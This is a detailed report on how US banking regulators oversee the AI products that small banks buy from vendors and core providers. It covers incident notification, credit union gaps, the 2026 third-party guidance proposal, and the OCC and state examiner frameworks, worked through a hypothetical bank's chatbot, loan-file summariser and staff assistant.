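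Even on the broad reading, the agencies would have to know that the relationship exists. The act requires a bank to notify its supervisor of a service relationship within 30 days of making the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The example bank presumably reported its core provider long ago, but it cannot report a model vendor whose name it does not know. The OCC has asked whether to create a registry where service providers would keep this information current themselves. If the registry also recorded subcontractors, it would show how many small banks depend on the same model, which no single bank can work out.

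An examination under the act would also cover only the work for banks. The act does not give the agencies general authority over how a model vendor trains or releases its models. It also has no procedure for designating a vendor as critical and supervising it directly, as authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom can. Covington expects debate over whether the OCC has the power to carry out some of the more ambitious ideas in its request, even for core providers, which the act clearly covers.

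### Notice when something goes wrong

In November 2021, the federal banking agencies adopted a rule requiring notice of computer-security incidents. Unlike the guidance, it binds both banks and their service providers, which have had to comply since May 2022. A service provider must tell each affected bank customer "as soon as possible" once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to do so. The rule defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it, so an accidental failure can count as well as an attack.

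The rule covers providers whose services fall under the Bank Service Company Act, including the core provider. Whether it helps with a problem in the chatbot depends on what goes wrong.

- **The model vendor has an outage**, and the chatbot stops working from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. This passes the four-hour mark, so the core provider should notify the bank if the disruption is material. The provider might argue that it is not, because customers can still phone and every account works normally.
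- **An intruder copies chat transcripts from the model vendor**, and the chatbot keeps running. The rule may not require the core provider to notify anyone, since nothing has disrupted the service. The bank would have to rely on the breach clauses in its contract, on the binding information security standards behind those clauses, and on state breach laws.
- **The vendor updates its model**, and the chatbot begins to tell customers that the fee is $25. One could argue that this harms the integrity of the system, but the provider is more likely to treat it as a wrong answer than as a security incident. The rule also exempts scheduled software updates that the provider has told its bank customers about in advance.

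The last case is the most typical of AI and the one in which the bank is least likely to be notified. Customers will probably find the mistake before the provider does, and the bank will learn of it when they complain about paying $10 more than the chatbot promised.

The rule does not require the model vendor to notify the example bank directly. If the Bank Service Company Act does not cover the vendor's work, the rule does not either. If the act does cover it, the vendor must notify only its own bank customers, and the example bank is a customer of the core provider. The vendor therefore has to inform the core provider under their private contract, and the core provider then has to decide whether its own duty to notify the bank applies. The core provider must notify the bank "as soon as possible", but that period starts only when it determines that the duty applies.

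### Why credit unions are worse placed

A credit union of the same size might use the same core provider and chatbot, but its supervisor, the NCUA, has no standing authority to examine the provider. Congress gave the NCUA that authority in 1998 to help it prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, but let the authority expire at the end of 2001. Since then, the NCUA has been able to ask credit unions about their vendors, but it can review a vendor only if the vendor agrees.

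The credit union gets some indirect protection if its provider also serves banks, because the banking agencies may examine the provider and make it fix faults that affect all its customers. A provider that serves only credit unions may have no federal examiner. Credit unions jointly own some of these providers to share the cost of technology that none could afford alone.

Incident notification rules differ in the same way. The 2021 rule requires service providers to notify banks, but credit unions fall outside its definition of a banking organization. The NCUA's own rule, in force since September 2023, requires a credit union to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours. That duty falls on the credit union, not the vendor, so the credit union depends on its contract to learn of an incident at the vendor.

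The GAO found in its May 2025 report on AI in finance that the NCUA, unlike the banking agencies, lacked adequate guidance on model risk and authority over technology service providers, on which credit unions increasingly rely for AI. The GAO again recommended that Congress consider granting that authority, as it first had in 2015. It also found that the NCUA's model risk guidance was too limited in scope and detail to help credit unions or examiners with AI. It recommended that the NCUA broaden the guidance to cover more of the models credit unions use, and the NCUA generally agreed.

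As of December 2026, Congress has not restored this authority to the NCUA. Credit union trade groups have long opposed the change, arguing that credit unions would pay for the examinations and that the NCUA could get much of what it needs from the banking agencies' reports. The second argument has some merit for the largest core providers, which the banking agencies examine anyway, but not for providers those agencies have no reason to examine. Joining the banking agencies' April 2026 guidance would have done little to fill the gap on model risk, because that guidance excludes the generative model in the chatbot.

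### The OCC's request and the responses

The OCC published its request for information about core providers in November 2025 and took comments until January 27, 2026. It had already spoken informally to community banks, which almost unanimously doubted that their core providers could supply what they needed to stay competitive, particularly for digital currencies and AI. It also cited an American Bankers Association poll in which institutions rated their satisfaction with core providers at 3.19 out of 5 and the providers' effectiveness at 2.78.

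These banks were worried about getting too little AI from their core providers, or getting it too late, so a bank that takes its provider's chatbot may not be a reluctant customer. A bank that wants a better chatbot from another company may find that its core provider limits unaffiliated products or charges the bank for access to its own data. It may then accept the core provider's chatbot because no other connects to its accounts without trouble. The OCC also asked about this problem, including how banks can verify that a product works as the provider advertises.

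American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked* reports that many of the letters called on regulators to divide the burden of oversight more evenly between banks and their suppliers. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association wanted regulators to examine more service providers, help develop common due diligence standards, and stop pressing community banks towards the top three or four companies. According to the same article, the association also asked for tougher resilience testing and incident reporting by core providers.

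ICBA accepted broad principles for third-party risk but complained that examiners sometimes apply them inconsistently or too prescriptively, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC*. ICBA also wanted less duplicated work and better access to useful information. Braid Technologies, which helps community banks run their own infrastructure, wrote that high switching costs effectively prevent banks from moving to another core provider. Braid has an interest in that conclusion, but banks had told the OCC much the same.

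Of these ideas, shared due diligence would help the example bank most. Hundreds of banks may now be sending the same core provider similar questions about the same chatbot, and each has to judge the reply alone, when one competent review could serve them all. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reported in August that the FDIC was in early talks with trade groups about a body that would certify technology companies after voluntary checks. For purchase (c), a certificate's value would depend on whether the reviewers examined the model and tested its answers or checked only the core provider's finances and security. The certificate would also have to expire, or lapse when the model changed.

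Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, later said the agency was following up with both core providers and banks, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould fleshes out goals for core provider review*. Gould also suggested that AI could help community lenders with limited resources compete. He may be right, but if the AI comes through the same few core providers, it could also make those lenders more dependent on them.

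### The statement of September 11, 2026

The agencies responded with an interagency statement, issued by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-47, on the "risk-based supervision of certain services" that core providers supply to community banks. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that core providers would come under more supervision, and that the regulators acknowledged these companies sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt their due diligence. The agencies titled the measure a statement, though Campbell calls it a proposed rule, and a statement cannot add to the powers Congress gave the agencies in the Bank Service Company Act.

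This is still an improvement for the example bank. An examiner at the core provider can ask for the model's name, the test results and the contract with the model vendor, and is much harder to refuse than a bank with $400 million in assets. One examination could benefit every bank that uses the product. But if examiners put the greatest risks first, they will look at payment processing and account records before a chatbot that answers questions about fees. The statement is also about core providers, so it does not settle whether examiners can examine the model vendor too. It also does not give the NCUA the authority it lacks over the same companies.

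Extra supervision does not make it easier to leave a provider, either. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) argues that an exit strategy means little if a bank cannot exit, and points to the fees that providers charge departing customers. The example bank can drop the chatbot more easily than the core system, because it switched the chatbot on and can presumably switch it off while keeping everything else. This ability to switch it off is the bank's strongest control over purchase (c), and the bank can use it without knowing whose model is inside. It would lose this control if the provider made the chatbot a fixed part of the product, or used a model in the background where the bank could not see it, such as to sort customers' payment disputes. Before it renews its core contract, the bank should therefore ask for a right to refuse new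 AI features, which may be easier to get than a right to audit them.

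## The September 2026 proposal to replace the third-party guidance

On September 11, 2026, the three banking agencies and the NCUA proposed new guidance on all third parties, the same day they issued their statement on core providers. The OCC (2026) lists the proposal as Bulletin 2026-46. If the agencies adopt it, they will rescind the 2023 guidance. Small banks would then have more freedom to decide how closely to monitor each vendor, but less official advice on how to do it.

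The agencies wanted to "move away from overly broad, process-driven approaches" and to encourage responsible innovation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). In the proposal, they also cite a May 2026 executive order directing the government to remove regulatory barriers for financial technology companies. The new guidance would be no more binding than the old. A bank would still be liable for what a vendor does when carrying out regulated banking activities.

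### Four components in place of five stages

The 2023 guidance follows a vendor relationship from planning to termination. The agencies would replace those five stages with four components:

- identifying and assessing the risks that apply;
- overseeing those risks in proportion to their significance;
- making informed decisions about the risks that remain, including whether to accept them;
- setting up appropriate governance.

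The example bank could fit its plan for the loan-file summariser in purchase (b) on one page. It might identify a missing lien as the main risk and have loan officers check every lien against the file. It could accept that the digest will sometimes get smaller details wrong, and make the chief credit officer responsible for reporting problems to the board.

The agencies would drop the lists of factors that accompany topics such as contract negotiation and monitoring in the 2023 guidance. They hope this will steer banks and examiners away from "check-the-box exercises" and towards material financial risks and violations of law. But a compliance officer who has never negotiated a software contract can learn from the current list that liability caps and indemnities deserve attention. The warning against rewarding a vendor's speed at the expense of accuracy is part of the advice on contracts,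 so the agencies would probably drop it too.

None of the seven main changes that Morrison Foerster describes is specific to AI, so a model vendor would come under the same general principles as a payroll company. The changes would give banks no more help with testing a model's answers than the 2023 text does. The agencies were almost certainly aware of the subject, since the OCC had listed AI among the essential services that third parties provide to banks in its November 2025 request for information.

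### Which relationships count as higher-risk

The agencies would drop the concept of critical activities, which now determines which vendors get the closest attention. They would instead ask banks to consider how likely each vendor relationship is to cause harm and how large that harm could be.

They would still single out some relationships as "higher-risk". In Morrison Foerster's summary, a relationship qualifies if a disruption to it could do either of the following:

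- result in a violation of law or regulation that is more than trivial;
- materially harm the bank's financial condition, where such a disruption is materially likely.

The law firm expects many relationships that banks now treat as critical to meet this definition. However, a significant effect on customers, which can make an activity critical under the 2023 guidance, would count only if it involved a violation of the law or a large cost to the bank.

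Suppose the example bank earns $4 million a year, which is 1% of its assets. The staff assistant in purchase (a) would not make its vendor higher-risk, because a month-long outage would cost the bank only $9,600 if each of the 60 employees lost an hour a week at $40 an hour. The vendor's status is less certain if employees paste in customer records, because an intruder could steal them from the vendor. The bank might then spend $120,000, or 3% of a year's profit, on letters and credit monitoring. If the bank had chosen the vendor carelessly, the theft could also expose a serious breach of the information security standards. But the assistant might keep running throughout, in which case it is doubtful that the theft would count as a disruption.

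If the summariser stopped working, loan officers would read the files themselves. A lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision on a complete application, so a short outage should not cause a violation. It could cause one if the bank had cut too many lending staff to get through the files by hand. The bank's own decisions can therefore make a vendor higher-risk even if the product stays the same.

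The chatbot in purchase (c) would not qualify as higher-risk on its own, because customers who could not use it would phone the bank. The core provider almost certainly would qualify, because the bank could miss legal deadlines for giving customers access to their deposits if the provider's main system were down for several days. The whole relationship, including the chatbot, would then be higher-risk because of the deposit and payment records. The new test applies to relationships, while the 2023 test applies to activities, so the bank would have even less reason to assess the chatbot separately.

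### A model that is often slightly wrong

The definition depends on what happens when a service is disrupted, but a language model more often causes trouble by giving wrong answers while running normally. Suppose customers ask the chatbot 2,000 questions a year about the overdraft fee, and it answers 5% of them with $25 instead of $35. If each of those 100 answers leads to one overdraft, customers pay $1,000 more than they expected. This would not hurt the bank's finances. A regulator might well consider 100 deceptive statements more than a trivial violation, but on a plain reading the chatbot would still fall outside the definition because no disruption caused them.

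The summariser's mistakes could be more expensive. If it summarises 200 loans a year and misses a lien in 2% of them without anyone noticing, the bank makes four loans a year with weaker collateral than it thinks. A default on one of them might cost $200,000, or 5% of a year's profit, even though the summariser was available every day.

The agencies' 2021 rule on security incidents covers services that an incident has disrupted or degraded, which suggests that they see a difference between the two. This weakens any reply that a disruption includes poor performance. The agencies could reply more convincingly that a bank should identify all the risks that apply, whatever label it gives the vendor. A bank that took the first component seriously would notice the wrong answers. But a compliance officer who is short of time will probably start with the vendors marked higher-risk, and may not review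 many others.

Adding "or performs poorly" to the definition would fix most of this. A product would still qualify only if its mistakes threatened a real violation or material harm, so the definition would not cover nearly every AI product, as the agencies might worry given that all language models make mistakes. Of the three purchases, the chatbot would probably qualify, the summariser might, and the assistant that only drafts internal letters would not. That seems better than a test that none of them meets.

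### Judgment, missing information and the list of vendors

Under the proposal, examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Morrison Foerster does not find this deference in the 2023 guidance. The agencies also write that departing from the guidance should not by itself lead to supervisory action, and that they do not expect banks to eliminate third-party risk.

A bank without AI specialists can still make a reasonable judgment. It might rate the summariser as low-risk because officers check every lien, and record that a manager looked at 20 loan files in June to confirm that they do. An examiner could assess that reasoning, but would have little to assess if the bank had recorded only that the vendor was reputable. Even so, deference is most useful to a bank whose staff already know what to look for. Where the compliance officer manages vendors in the time left over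 from other work, a principle such as proportionate oversight may be harder to use than a list.

The agencies acknowledge that some readers saw the 2023 guidance as discouraging banks from dealing with newer companies. A newer company may have a short record, refuse site visits or be unable to share some of what a bank requests. The bank could decide that other factors make up for this. The 2023 guidance already allows for alternatives when information is missing, so the change is partly one of tone, but it could matter to the small software firm that sells the summariser. A bank might accept the firm's short financial history if the bank pays by the month, keeps all the original documents and can go back to reading them.

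An offsetting factor has to address the same risk as the missing information. If the software firm won't say which companies receive the borrowers' tax returns, good references and a free trial don't help, because neither shows where the data goes. The bank can more easily work around a model vendor's silence about its training data, since it can at least test the product on its own files.

The agencies would also relax their expectations about record-keeping. In 2023, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies described a complete inventory of third parties as part of sound risk management. They now write that an inventory "may be useful", and that a bank may decide not to keep extensive records of limited-risk relationships, such as those for clerical tasks, legal advice or building security. A bank could easily classify an AI assistant that drafts letters for staff as clerical.

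The bank should list it anyway, because when a model vendor reports a breach, the bank needs to find out quickly which of its products use that vendor's models. For a bank of this size, it would be enough to have a single page listing each AI product, its supplier, the model if known, and the tasks employees use it for.

### Sharing the work

The agencies accept that banks can reduce third-party risk through "new arrangements". A bank could join a consortium that works on the problem, take part in a standard-setting organisation, or consider work by consultants, auditors or law firms. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for the example bank, which has nobody who can test a model properly.

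A consortium would make rare errors easier to find. Suppose the summariser misses a lien in one of every 200 files that contain one. A bank that tests it on 30 such files has an 86% chance of seeing no omissions. If 20 banks each contribute 30 files, the chance falls to about 5%. They could also split the cost of a specialist, so a $60,000 review would cost each bank $3,000. The banks would have to remove borrowers' details from the files or share only the results, and they would all need to use the same version of the product. A bank that lends mainly to farmers would learn less if the other banks' 570 files were about shops and offices.

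The certification body that the FDIC is discussing with trade groups could serve as the standard-setting organisation. The law firm Clark Hill describes a July draft of the plan in *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). The body would probably be called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization. Independent assessors would check vendors against published standards, and banks could look up certified companies and products in a registry. The scope is wide enough to include individual models. The organisation would also keep monitoring vendors after certifying them.

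Clark Hill asks who would pay for the organisation once it is running, whether it would have the expertise to certify new technology, and whether certification would become compulsory in practice. If certification did become compulsory, the software firm behind the summariser might struggle to afford an assessment that a large model vendor could easily pay for. In August it was also unclear whether the Federal Reserve would take part.

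One advantage of outside reviewers is that a bank can hire one now. If the bank relies instead on a review the vendor paid for, it should account for the reviewer's incentive to please the vendor.

Under any of these arrangements, a bank would still have to do some of the review itself. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars expects shared standards to reduce duplicated work, but not to replace a bank's own analysis of, for example, the effect on its customers. An assessor could test how accurately the chatbot reads fee schedules in general, but the bank would have to check that the chatbot has the bank's current schedule. Relying on a shared reviewer also creates a new risk, because a fault the reviewer misses could go unnoticed at hundreds of banks.

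### What the trade groups asked for in May

ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) describes a joint paper setting out the changes the industry wanted. The Consumer Bankers Association, ICBA and two financial technology groups published it in May 2026, four months before the proposal, following a roundtable held that month. Participants included JPMorgan Chase, Fiserv and Anthropic, so some large vendors were present for the discussion of vendors' bargaining power. The organisers promised not to attribute comments, so it is impossible to tell who held which view.

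The trade groups thought the 2023 guidance was basically sound and asked the agencies to keep its level of detail. Banks said that when a vendor was reluctant to provide information, they could point to a specific passage. Some feared losing this leverage if the agencies made the text more general. One participant cited the exclusion of generative AI from the model risk guidance as the kind of change that could do harm. In September, the agencies proposed removing much of the detail the groups wanted to keep.

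The example bank has almost no leverage over a model vendor, whether or not the guidance gives it a passage to quote. As with the model risk guidance, the bank's main loss would be indirect, if large banks stopped obtaining documents that vendors then share with smaller customers.

The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors also argued that examiners should not criticise a bank for lacking information that no vendor will provide. The agencies' language on reasonable judgment and offsetting factors largely meets this request. The groups wanted banks to be able to report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, so that the agencies could spot patterns and decide which companies to examine under the Bank Service Company Act. This would suit small banks well, because 300 reports of the same refusal would give the agencies a reason to act that a single refusal to a bank with $400 million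 in assets does not.

The groups conceded that the act may not cover every technology vendor and that the agencies have a limited number of examiners, but they said the job would be manageable because only a handful of cloud companies and model vendors matter here. The changes that Morrison Foerster describes do not include a reporting system of this kind.

On fourth parties, the groups wanted the agencies to confirm that a bank's responsibilities extend only to companies it has contracts with. The 2023 guidance emphasizes how a third party manages its own suppliers, and this change would turn that emphasis into a firm limit. The groups noted that banks can face legal obstacles even in asking to see a vendor's contract with its subcontractor. Still, some banks might take the limit as permission not to ask a core provider which model it uses or how it tests a new version.

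The paper's most ambitious proposal is to shift from checks before purchase towards real-time monitoring. The Consumer Bankers Association and its partners argue that vendors update AI models continuously, and that even a cooperative vendor may be unable to explain fully how a model was developed. Examiners may then demand documents that do not exist while missing problems that appear only in use. The groups want banks to focus on the most serious risks, monitor vendors continuously and prepare "circuit breakers", which are controls, contract rights and backup plans that let a bank detect a failing service, isolate it and switch to another provider or to manual work.

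A bank with 60 employees can manage the circuit breaker more easily than the monitoring. It can decide in advance who may switch off the chatbot, on what evidence, and who will answer the extra phone calls. The groups admit that real-time monitoring tools are still at an early stage. Software can detect within seconds that a chatbot has stopped responding, but someone must give it the correct fee before it can detect a misquoted one.

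The groups also want the agencies to confirm that banks may use AI to review vendors' documents, with people overseeing the important decisions. The example bank could have its staff assistant summarise a vendor's audit report to save time on a first reading. But the assistant might leave out a problem the auditor found, just as the summariser might leave out a lien.

### Customers' interests and the comment period

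The May paper names no consumer organisation among its authors or the roundtable's participants. Customers have different interests from banks and vendors. When a bank accepts the risk that its chatbot will sometimes be wrong, it does so on behalf of customers who will never hear about the decision. In the overdraft example, those customers would pay the bank the unexpected $1,000.

This is a good argument for once again treating a significant effect on customers as enough reason for closer oversight. Supporters of the proposal could correctly reply that consumer protection law still applies and that violations of it remain a stated priority, but enforcement usually comes after customers have lost money, and vendor checks are meant to prevent the loss.

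On November 13, the agencies extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America also reports that the NCUA plans to rescind its existing third-party guidance and review related documents. Credit unions would then have the same guidance as banks, although the NCUA could still review a vendor only with the vendor's consent.

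### The Federal Reserve's draft guide for community banks

The Federal Reserve has separately proposed a third-party risk guide for the "traditional community banks" that it supervises, and has extended that comment period to December 16 as well. The guide would be intended for the example bank only if the bank had a state charter, belonged to the Federal Reserve System and counted as traditional. Other small banks could still read the guide, but the agencies that examine them would not have issued it.

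Small banks had to wait for a guide after the 2023 guidance, but this time they can comment on a draft guide together with the proposed guidance. All three banking agencies issued the 2024 guide. If their plan to rescind existing third-party guidance covers that guide, small banks under the OCC and the FDIC will lose its questions and examples unless those two agencies write a replacement.

A small bank commenting on the proposal could ask for a worked example involving AI, which the 2024 guide lacks. A good example would be a chatbot that never breaks down but regularly misquotes a fee, because the agencies would have to say whether they consider that a disruption.

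## Examiner manuals for AI from the states and the OCC

If the September proposal becomes final, examiners will have to decide whether a bank's judgment about a vendor was reasonable. CSBS, the state supervisors' association, released AI examination material in September 2026, and the OCC published an AI supervisory framework on November 4. Both could help examiners make that decision, and both cover generative AI, which the April model risk guidance leaves out.

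### What examiners were already asking

Examiners were asking about AI before either document existed. In June, the Daily Record (2026) quoted one anonymous source as saying that AI comes up in every bank examination. Regulators raised it in writing and in conversation, mostly to learn how banks were using it, and were not yet telling banks what to do. One source is unlikely to know what happens at several thousand small banks, so "every" may be an exaggeration.

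*US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) lists three subjects that US regulators have raised: how banks use advanced models, what limits they set, and how they monitor them. The example bank could answer questions on all three for the staff assistant in purchase (a), because it chose the settings and wrote the rules for employees. It would struggle to do so for the chatbot in purchase (c), because the core provider wrote the instructions and keeps the transcripts.

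Without written material, examiners have to make up their own questions. One might ask how long the vendor keeps employees' prompts, while another might ask only whether the board has discussed AI. Bankers had already complained to the OCC about inconsistent examinations of their vendors, and a common set of questions should reduce that problem for AI.

### The state material

CSBS published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, as Pape reported. A small bank can read the questions and collect the documents before a visit. The tiers sort uses of AI by risk so that an examiner with a few days at a bank can decide where to spend them.

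State examiners supervise most small banks. CSBS's *2025 Annual Report* counts 3,472 state-supervised banks with more than $8.38 trillion in assets. They make up about 79% of US banks but hold only 33% of the industry's assets. Their average size is about $2.4 billion, but most are smaller because a few large banks raise the average. If the example bank has a state charter, its examiner may ask the CSBS questions.

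The association does not supervise banks, and each state agency decides whether to use the material. Examiners in different states could therefore ask different questions of two banks that are the same size and use the same chatbot.

State agencies supervise more than banks, and PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes the material as a first attempt to define AI oversight at financial technology companies too. According to CSBS, state-licensed money transmitters handled $10 trillion in payments for US consumers. If a bank works with one of them, a state examiner could ask that company about its AI directly. The software firm behind the loan-file summariser in purchase (b) probably needs no such licence because it only sells a program to banks. The bank would therefore have to get answers from it without a state examiner's help.

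### What the OCC means by "super intelligence"

The OCC's framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, uses "superintelligence" for whatever federal law previously called artificial intelligence. This covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The term ordinarily has a narrower meaning, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Following an executive order published on October 2, 2026, the OCC's definition also includes the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of these technologies. This addition probably makes little practical difference, because examiners cannot inspect a technology's promise.

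The OCC's term "super intelligence" therefore covers a card-fraud score and a chatbot, even one that misquotes an overdraft fee. A national bank can keep writing "AI" in its own policies, but its staff should recognise the new term, or its abbreviation SI, when an examiner asks for a list of systems.

The OCC says in a footnote that its April model risk principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as the fraud score, and that the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic models. The framework partly fills the gap left by the April exclusion, but only for examiners at banks the OCC supervises.

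The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The example bank would use its staff assistant in a similar way.

### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC lists sixteen components, which are areas of control that AI may affect, and groups them under six "pillars". Two of the components appear under two pillars each. The last column of the table below illustrates how each pillar applies to the loan-file summariser and is not the OCC's text.

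| Pillar | Components | What the example bank might show an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A note that the product summarises loan files and does not recommend approvals |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | A short account of what a missing lien could cost |
| Control | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | The rule that loan officers check liens, income and debts against the file |
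| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The name of the responsible manager, and a record of corrections |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | A plan for reading files by hand if the product fails |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Test results, the contract, and an outside auditor's review |

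The first component suits a product with one task. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, a bank may record what a system is and is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank can do this for the summariser in half a page. For the staff assistant, it would have to list the approved tasks and then notice when employees go beyond them.

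The component on human controls covers two arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the system as it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A loan officer who compares the system's digest with the loan file is in the loop. An officer who signs every digest without opening the file leaves the same sign-off record, so an examiner who wants to tell which is happening should ask to see corrections. If officers have made no corrections in 200 digests, either the product is very good or they are not checking its output.

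Nobody at the bank reads the chatbot's answers before customers do, so the bank can have at most a human on the loop, meaning someone who monitors the chatbot and can intervene. That person needs time to read the transcripts and must get them soon enough to act on them. A manager who has the authority to switch the chatbot off but learns of errors from customer complaints is not monitoring it.

In the component on performance monitoring, the OCC distinguishes average performance from rare events that could cause material harm. The distinction matters for the summariser because 99% of its statements could be accurate and it could still omit a lien that costs the bank $200,000.

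### Where the three purchases fall

The OCC's main idea is that control should depend on what happens if a system fails, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people watch it, much more than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The April guidance would not treat the simple agent as a model if it only followed fixed rules.

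The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers. Morrison Foerster lists further factors an examiner may consider, such as whether a decision is reversible and how sensitive the data is. These factors lead to different conclusions when applied to the three purchases.

| Factor | (a) Staff assistant | (b) Loan-file summariser | (c) Customer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible bad mistake | A wrong statement in a letter | A missing lien on a loan the bank then makes | The wrong fee, quoted to many customers |
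| Reversibility | Easy before the letter goes out | Hard once the bank has paid out the loan | The bank can repay the customers it can identify |
| Authority handed over | Very little | Little, if officers read the file | It answers customers by itself |
| Human oversight | The employee who asked for the draft | The loan officer | Nobody before the customer reads the answer |
| Data | Internal, if staff follow the rules | Borrowers' tax returns | Customers' account records |

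The staff assistant belongs near the bottom because it is nearly identical to the drafting model in the OCC's example. It would move up if employees pasted in customer records or let it send messages by itself.

The other two, the summariser and the chatbot, are harder to rank. The summariser's mistakes cost the bank more, but a person reads its digest and makes the decision. The chatbot's mistakes cost less, but nobody checks its answers before they reach customers. An examiner most concerned with losses would rank the summariser higher, while one most concerned with autonomy would choose the chatbot. Both seem to belong in the middle. The summariser would move up if it began recommending approvals or if officers stopped reading the files.

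The chatbot's risk classification would rise if the core provider let it refund fees. Each refund would be only $35, but a customer who found wording that always worked could share it online, and 1,000 improper refunds would cost $35,000. The core provider could add this ability in an update without the bank choosing it, so the bank should classify the chatbot again whenever it can take a new kind of action. The OCC's emphasis on authority makes this step easy to remember.

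The OCC's factors address wrong answers better than the disruption test in the September proposal for third-party guidance. They include harm to customers and a lack of human review, so they can cover a chatbot that runs without disruption but gives wrong answers.

A state examiner who uses the CSBS tiers may rank a product differently from an OCC examiner. CSBS published its tiers about seven weeks before the OCC published its own, and nothing requires the two sets to agree. The same chatbot could fall in different tiers at a state bank and a national bank, even though customers faced the same risk. Either examiner would need to know what the product does, who could lose money and who checks it, so a bank that has recorded these facts should be able to answer both.

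### What the OCC says about vendors

Third-party and vendor risk is one of the sixteen components, and the OCC places it under assurance, along with testing and audit. That pillar is meant to provide evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". On this view, an examiner looking at the summariser would want evidence that it still works, as well as evidence that the bank chose the software firm carefully two years ago.

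Vendors also come up in several other components. The points below are from Morrison Foerster's summary.

- **Origin.** A bank's inventory may record where each system came from, and origin is one of the factors in classifying risk.
- **Checking.** The scope, frequency and independence of model risk work may depend on how far the bank relies on third-party models or models that their makers update continuously.
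- **Changes.** A bank may revisit its privacy analysis when the model, the provider, the data or the purpose changes.
- **Dependence.** Reports to management may cover concentrations, such as several products that depend on one supplier.
- **Failure.** For its more important or autonomous systems, a bank may prepare and test ways to contain a problem, suspend the system and carry on without it.

The attention to changes improves on the 2023 third-party guidance, whose long list of things to monitor leaves out changes to the product. The example bank could ask the software firm to report each new model version and then review how the product handles borrowers' data. It could do the same for the chatbot only if the core provider notified it of changes, which the provider may never do.

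Recording each model's origin would help the bank see whether its three products depend on the same model vendor. The bank can only learn this if the software firm and the core provider name their vendors, and an examiner's question about it gives the bank a good reason to press them.

The OCC also addresses outsiders' AI agents that reach the bank through its own channels. For example, a customer's AI agent might log in to the bank's website or ask its chatbot about a fee. The bank would have no contract with the agent's maker, so neither due diligence nor a vendor list would cover the agent. The bank would have to rely on the controls it uses for human customers, such as login checks and payment limits, and decide whether they still work against software that can retry thousands of times.

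These examiner manuals don't give a bank new rights against a vendor. If a model vendor refuses to describe its testing, the bank can tell the examiner that it asked, but it will still have no test results.

### Whether the questions become expectations

The OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use the framework at community banks, where they should adapt their work to the bank's size and complexity. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

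Much of the wording fits this position, since Morrison Foerster's summary lists many things a bank "may" do. But the OCC also writes that the risks of AI "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled" under the bank's risk management framework. That is an expectation in the ordinary sense, although the OCC can fairly say it is not new because it adds nothing to the general duty to manage risk.

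Banks will probably treat the rest as expectations too. Schroeder writes that banks typically comply closely with this kind of guidance even though it is not binding. For example, if an examiner asks for an inventory of AI systems and the bank does not have one, the compliance officer makes sure that it does before the next visit. The inventory then becomes a yearly task, although nobody has required it. The OCC admitted last year that banks had come to treat annual validation as compulsory, although its guidance had never said so.

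The state material may already be taking the same path. CSBS made its use optional, but by mid-November PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that states were moving AI oversight into routine supervision and giving banks "expectations" for documenting their use of AI. "Expectations" may be the reporter's word rather than the states', but bankers who read it will probably start documenting their use of AI anyway.

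Cautious readers can also treat an optional practice as a requirement. Under the OCC's governance component, a board may establish a risk appetite for AI, meaning a statement of how much risk it will accept. The OCC says elsewhere that banks are not required to define a separate one for AI, but a compliance officer who wants to avoid any argument will draft one anyway.

Examiners need to rely on "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" for most formal criticism, and banks' own behaviour could change those standards. If most banks adopt the OCC's components because examiners ask about them, the components may become generally accepted practice. An examiner could then cite what other banks do without mentioning the framework.

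The OCC has left examiners less room to turn questions into demands than its older model risk guidance did. That guidance told banks what sound practice was, while this framework is addressed to examiners and says banks are not expected to use it. A banker can point to that statement when an examiner makes an unreasonable request. Examiners also need to ask questions to learn about a bank, and a manager who has to explain how the bank's chatbot works may find that nobody there understands it. Keeping the questions private would not help small banks, because large banks would still learn them from their lawyers.

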